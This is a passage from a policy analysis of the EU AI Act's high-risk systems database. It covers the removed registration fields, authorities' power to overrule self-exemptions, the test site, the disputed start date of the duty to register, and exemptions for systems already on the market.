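In explaining the compromise, Recital 22 keeps the Council's phrase about market surveillance and public accountability, and states that a simpler form would strike "a better balance" without undermining the Act's protection. It does not explain why these two fields had to be removed. Point 7 would have required little work from providers, since they must write the assessment anyway and could have summarised it in a few sentences. Dropping both fields can save only a fraction of the €100 that the Commission attributed to the whole duty.

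Companies may have had another reason to welcome the loss of point 7, which would have made them publish a legal argument that a competitor, a rejected applicant or an authority could later use against them. The EDPB and EDPS valued that exposure because it gave providers a reason to think before they claimed the exemption.

Suppose Tarnik also sells MailTray, another invented product, which sorts incoming job applications by vacancy and puts incomplete ones in a separate folder. Tarnik considers this a narrow procedural task. The table compares MailTray's entry under the 2024 rules with its entry under the current European Commission text of Annex VIII.

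| Section B of Annex VIII | Entry under the 2024 text | Entry since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Provider | Tarnik Software, Brno, with contact details | Same |
| 2 and 3. Person filing; authorised representative | None | Same |
| 4. Trade name and reference | MailTray 2, product code TS-120 | Same |
| 5. Intended purpose | Sorts job applications by vacancy and completeness | Same |
| 6. Condition relied on | Article 6(3)(a), narrow procedural task | Same |
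| 7. Summary of the grounds | The program checks only the vacancy number and attachments; it does not assess applicants, and a recruiter opens every incomplete application | No longer required |
| 8. Status | On the market | Same |
| 9. Member States | Czechia, Germany | No longer required |

A trade union reading the current entry can still see that MailTray exists, who makes it, what it is for and which exemption Tarnik claims. It can compare the program's purpose with the condition for that exemption, and it may well wonder whether recruiters ever open the separate folder. If they don't, the program is in effect rejecting people. Under the 2024 rules, the entry would have contained Tarnik's answer, and the union could have checked it with recruiters who use the program, but now the union has to ask Tarnik, which doesn't have to reply.

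The union also can't tell from the entry whether anyone sells MailTray in its country. It won't find the program's public-sector users in the database either, because they have no duty to register. Researchers will at least be able to count how often providers rely on each of the four conditions and look for purposes that fit them badly.

### How an authority can overrule a provider

Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a system exempted by its provider is high-risk must evaluate it against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If the authority concludes that the provider was wrong, it orders the provider to meet the full high-risk requirements and can set a deadline. If the system is also in use in other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other Member States.

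A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements can be fined even if it then complies. Article 80 provides no fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time, so a company with a doubtful case risks little by claiming the exemption until someone objects.

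Article 80(8) expressly allows authorities to use the database in their checks. An inspector could search it for recruitment tools and pick out entries that look wrong. An entry that claims the exemption for preparatory tasks but describes a system that rates applicants' suitability would be easy to spot, because rating people is profiling. In less obvious cases, the inspector can request the written assessment under Article 6(4) without any prior suspicion, then decide whether there is sufficient reason to open an evaluation.

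Removing point 7 makes this slower, because the inspector has to write to the providers and wait for their files instead of reading a few hundred summaries and choosing the weakest. Removing point 9 means some of those letters will go to companies with no customers in the inspector's country. If the Commission's estimate of 1,485 companies is about right, a well-staffed authority could cope with both problems.

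The loss of point 7 is more serious for everyone else, because Article 6(4) gives only authorities the right to see the assessment. Anyone who suspects that a system was wrongly exempted can complain to the authority under Article 85, but has to do so without knowing the provider's reasons.

The July 2026 law also moved some of these cases to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models. With some exceptions, the Office now has sole responsibility for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and for systems based on a general-purpose model that the provider or another company in its group developed. If OpenAI exempted a recruitment tool built on one of its own models, the Office would review that decision instead of a national authority.

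This affects the penalty for not registering. The Office can fine breaches of any applicable provision of the Act, including those that Article 99(4) does not list, so it can fine a failure to register under Article 49(2). If Tarnik built MailTray on another company's model and failed to register it, any penalty would depend on the rules of the Member State concerned. Article 99(1) requires those rules to cover every infringement but allows penalties milder than a fine.

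## Building the database: the test site, the delay to 2027 and the disputed start date

Tarnik could not have registered MailTray in the summer of 2026 because the Commission had put only a test site online. The real database is reportedly due in the second half of 2027. The July 2026 amendments postponed most rules for Annex III systems to December 2027, but not the article that contains the duty to register, so it is disputed whether that duty already applies.

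### The test site

The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* carries the label "POC", for proof of concept, although its home page calls it the "official database". In late August 2026 it listed 23 systems, 18 providers and 22 deployments (registered uses of a system). Their contents show that these are trial entries.

The European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page shows each system's number, name, provider, Annex III area and status, and the information the system uses. That information is "ABC" for one system and "TESTING DATA" for another. A medical diagnosis program appears under employment. A power-grid manager and a water-management system appear under essential services, although real ones may count as critical infrastructure and belong in a national register. The trial entries don't show whether the finished form would stop a provider from making that mistake.

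According to the same page, users can look up a system's "compliance status with the AI Act", but the status column shows only whether a system is on the market, in service, out of service or recalled. Annex VIII has no field for an authority's finding that a system complies, so "On Market" does not mean that an authority has approved the system.

On the European Commission's *Deployments* page, eleven of the first 15 entries are dated 18 June 2026, which suggests that someone loaded them together. The latest is dated 17 August. The entries list a Stockholm border agency as the user of a farm-monitoring program, the German federal police as the user of a chatbot that its provider has recalled, and a deployer called "six-seven". Two features of this list would be useful in the real database. It shows the system's status next to the name of the public body, so a reader could spot an authority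 that had registered a product since recalled. It also shows a date, which Section C of Annex VIII does not require. If that is the date of registration, a reader who knew when an authority began using a tool could check whether the authority had registered in time.

Several entries on the European Commission's *Providers* page link to the websites of public authorities, including Spain's AI supervision agency, Malta's digital innovation authority and Austria's interior ministry. The Spanish agency also appears as a deployer. National authorities were apparently trying out the forms, though anyone could have entered these links. Another provider's entry lists Google's search page as its website.

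Providers must pass an identity check, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the site. The check can establish who filed an entry but not whether the entry is true. It may also be stricter in some Member States than in others, because the required documents vary. The name "six-seven" is weak evidence of how well the check works, because a test site may not run it at all.

### The launch date

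Article 71 requires the Commission to set up the database but gives no date for opening it. The original date follows from Article 113, which applies the Act from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. Providers were to start registering Annex III systems on that day, so the database had to be ready by then.

On 28 July, five days before the deadline, the news outlet Euractiv reported that the database would not be ready on time. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, wrote that it appeared to have been delayed until the second half of 2027.

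Official timelines neither confirm nor contradict this. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has no entry for the database, and the Commission's page on Article 71 gives no opening date. The European Parliament's research-service briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones, but the database's launch is not among them.

The 2027 date rests on Euractiv's report, as accounts of two AI Board meetings do not confirm it. The Board, which brings together the Member States, would be a natural place for an announcement because the Commission must consult it when updating the database's functional specifications. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), an account of the meeting on 20 March, does not mention the database. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) lists the topics of the meeting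 on 17 September as enforcement priorities, recent incidents, cooperation on market surveillance, conformity assessment and transparency duties.

Whether providers can register on time depends on when in that half-year the database opens. If it opens in July 2027, they will have five months to register before the main rules for Annex III systems apply on 2 December. If it opens at the end of December, a company that wants to launch a recruitment tool earlier that month will be required to register before the database is open.

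### Does the duty to register already apply?

Before the July 2026 amendments, the rules for classifying Annex III systems, the requirements those systems must meet and the duty to register them were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that help providers show compliance were late. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

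Parliament and the Council therefore postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. They left Section 5 of that chapter, which contains Article 49, and Chapter VIII, which contains Article 71, where they were. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces the amended list of dates, which gives the following result for Annex III systems:

| Provision | Place in the Act | Applies from |
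|---|---|---|
| Classification as high-risk (Article 6) | Chapter III, Section 1 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements such as accuracy and human oversight | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties of providers and deployers, including the fundamental rights impact assessment | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duty to register (Article 49) | Chapter III, Section 5 | 2 August 2026 |
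| Real-world tests (Article 60) | Chapter VI | 2 August 2026 |
| The database (Article 71) | Chapter VIII | 2 August 2026 |

On a literal reading, providers have had to register any new Annex III system since 2 August 2026. Henning noted before that date that the text could be read this way. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says in general terms that companies must check the date for each duty, and warns that anyone who assumes a "blanket extension" may overlook duties that still apply. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes the deferral as "limited to Chapter III". The amendment covers only three of that chapter's five sections, but a reader could conclude from this description that Article 49, which is in Chapter III, has been deferred too.

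The explanation in recital 40 of the amending law gives the literal reading some support. There, the European Parliament and Council of the EU refer specifically to Sections 1, 2 and 3, and justify the delay by the lack of standards and national authorities, neither of which a company needs in order to describe its product in an online form.

Providers and public bodies can't yet complete the registration form properly. A provider's entry for a high-risk system must include the declaration of conformity, in which the provider confirms that the system meets requirements that don't apply until December 2027. A public body would have to summarise a fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act doesn't yet require it to carry out.

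The alternative reading is that Article 49 applies but does not yet cover any system. Paragraphs 1 and 3 concern "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. Paragraph 2 concerns systems self-exempted under Article 6(3), which is also postponed. A defender of the literal reading could answer that Article 49(1) refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list is already public. This argument is weaker because the list has legal effect only through Article 6(2).

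The alternative reading causes a problem for Article 60, which covers testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions. The European Commission says that the Act's measures to support innovation, which include Article 60, have applied since August 2026. If no Annex III system is high-risk before December 2027, providers have nothing to test under that article until then. But if Article 60 already applies to Annex III systems, providers must register their tests in a database that has not opened.

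No official text addresses the conflict directly. The FAQ on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk states that the obligations for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, and elsewhere lists registration among providers' obligations. Together, the two answers imply that registration starts on that date too. An April 2026 version of the Commission's FAQ also suggests this, because it presents Article 16, which is in the postponed Section 3, as the overview of providers' duties, including registration. However, an FAQ does not bind a court, and neither version explains why Article 49 would start later than Article 113 provides.

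The alternative reading is the better one. EU courts consider a provision's context and purpose as well as its wording, and under the literal reading companies would have to file declarations about requirements that do not yet apply. The Commission could also be accused of being in breach of Article 71 since August 2026, though it could reply that the article sets no opening date.

The disputed start date may matter little in practice. The €15 million fines for failing to register apply through Articles 16 and 26, which are both postponed. A provider under the AI Office's supervision is slightly more exposed because the Office has a wider power to fine, but the lack of a working database would be a strong defence. National authorities could in theory use Article 83 to order a provider to register, but the provider would have no working database to register in.

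### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2), which exempts many older systems from the Act, will affect the contents of the database more than the dispute over Article 49 will. Under the amended article, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The old cut-off was 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording side by side.

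The new phrase is imprecise because the sections of Chapter III start to apply on different dates between August 2025 and August 2028. For Annex III systems, 2 December 2027 is the natural choice because the classification and the main duties begin then. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, uses that date in an interview in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026).

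If this is right, the literal reading of Article 49 matters little in practice. A high-risk system first sold to private firms in March 2027 would fall outside the whole Act, including the duty to register, until its provider redesigned it.

The exemption also covers units supplied after the cut-off. According to recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the cut-off can keep supplying other units of the same type and model without meeting additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

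Suppose Tarnik first sells ShortRank 3 to a department store on 1 March 2027, and sells it only to private employers. The program will not be in the database when the rules start on 2 December, and Tarnik can sell new copies in 2028 or 2032 without registering it. If Tarnik replaces the scoring model in June 2028 with one that also rates video interviews, that would probably be a significant change, and Tarnik would have to register the program and meet all the other requirements.

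Suppose another company writes ClaimSort, a fictional program that assesses housing-benefit claims for councils, and Veldermond puts it into service on 15 September 2027. ClaimSort will also be missing from the database in December, but providers and deployers of older systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists. Veldermond's residents could therefore wait almost three years for an entry. If ClaimSort were first sold on 10 January 2028 instead, its provider would have to register it before the sale, and the council would have to register its use before starting.

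ShortRank is harder to classify if Tarnik sells it to councils as well as shops. Article 111(2) does not say whether a general product counts as "intended to be used by public authorities" because some of its customers are public authorities. If it does, Tarnik and Veldermond have to comply by August 2030. Otherwise, the council's use of an unchanged ShortRank might never appear in the database.

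Even the European Commission's guidance is unreliable on these dates. The August 2026 version of its Service Desk FAQ still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems and 31 December 2030 as the deadline for those used by public authorities. The December date is actually the Article 111(1) deadline for AI components of the EU's large IT systems listed in Annex X that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2027.

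If Tarnik first sold MailTray, a self-exempted system, in 2026, it cannot rely on Article 111(2), which mentions only high-risk systems. It can argue that Article 49(2) requires registration before a system goes on the market, and that MailTray was already on the market when the duty took effect. This argument is reasonable, but on the literal reading of Article 113 it works only if MailTray was first sold before 2 August 2026.

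The database is therefore likely to contain few of the high-risk systems in use when it opens. Someone who searches it for recruitment tools in January 2028 may find a few new products and none of the established ones, but this would not mean that employers had stopped using the older products.

Soares interviewed several critics of the rule in April 2026, while the amendments were still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it "a loophole" and said it gave companies a reason to put their riskier systems on the market early, because those systems have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, expected that a large part of the high-risk systems sold before December 2027 would never have to comply.

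These predictions may be too pessimistic. Software companies revise their products often, and a recruitment tool from 2027 may look outdated by 2030, whereas old machines can run unchanged for decades. Some exemption is also reasonable, because without one a company that lawfully sold a product could have to withdraw or rebuild it when the law changed. But the provider is the first to judge whether a redesign is significant, and has good reason to call it minor. An authority that wants to check will not find the older version in the database.

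### Experience with national registers

Two national registers are reason to doubt that a register will fill up simply because a government has opened one. For *Focus on AI in central government*, published in October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public organisations about the AI they used or were trying out. They reported 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the Dutch government's public algorithm register. Registration was not legally required at the time.

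The United Kingdom made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's March 2025 report, *Use of AI in Government*. The UK mandate was government policy and carried no fines. The EU duty is binding law, and the ban on public authorities using unregistered systems gives suppliers a stronger reason to register. The Dutch auditors could measure the gap because they asked each organisation what it used. An authority that relied on the EU database alone would see only registered systems.
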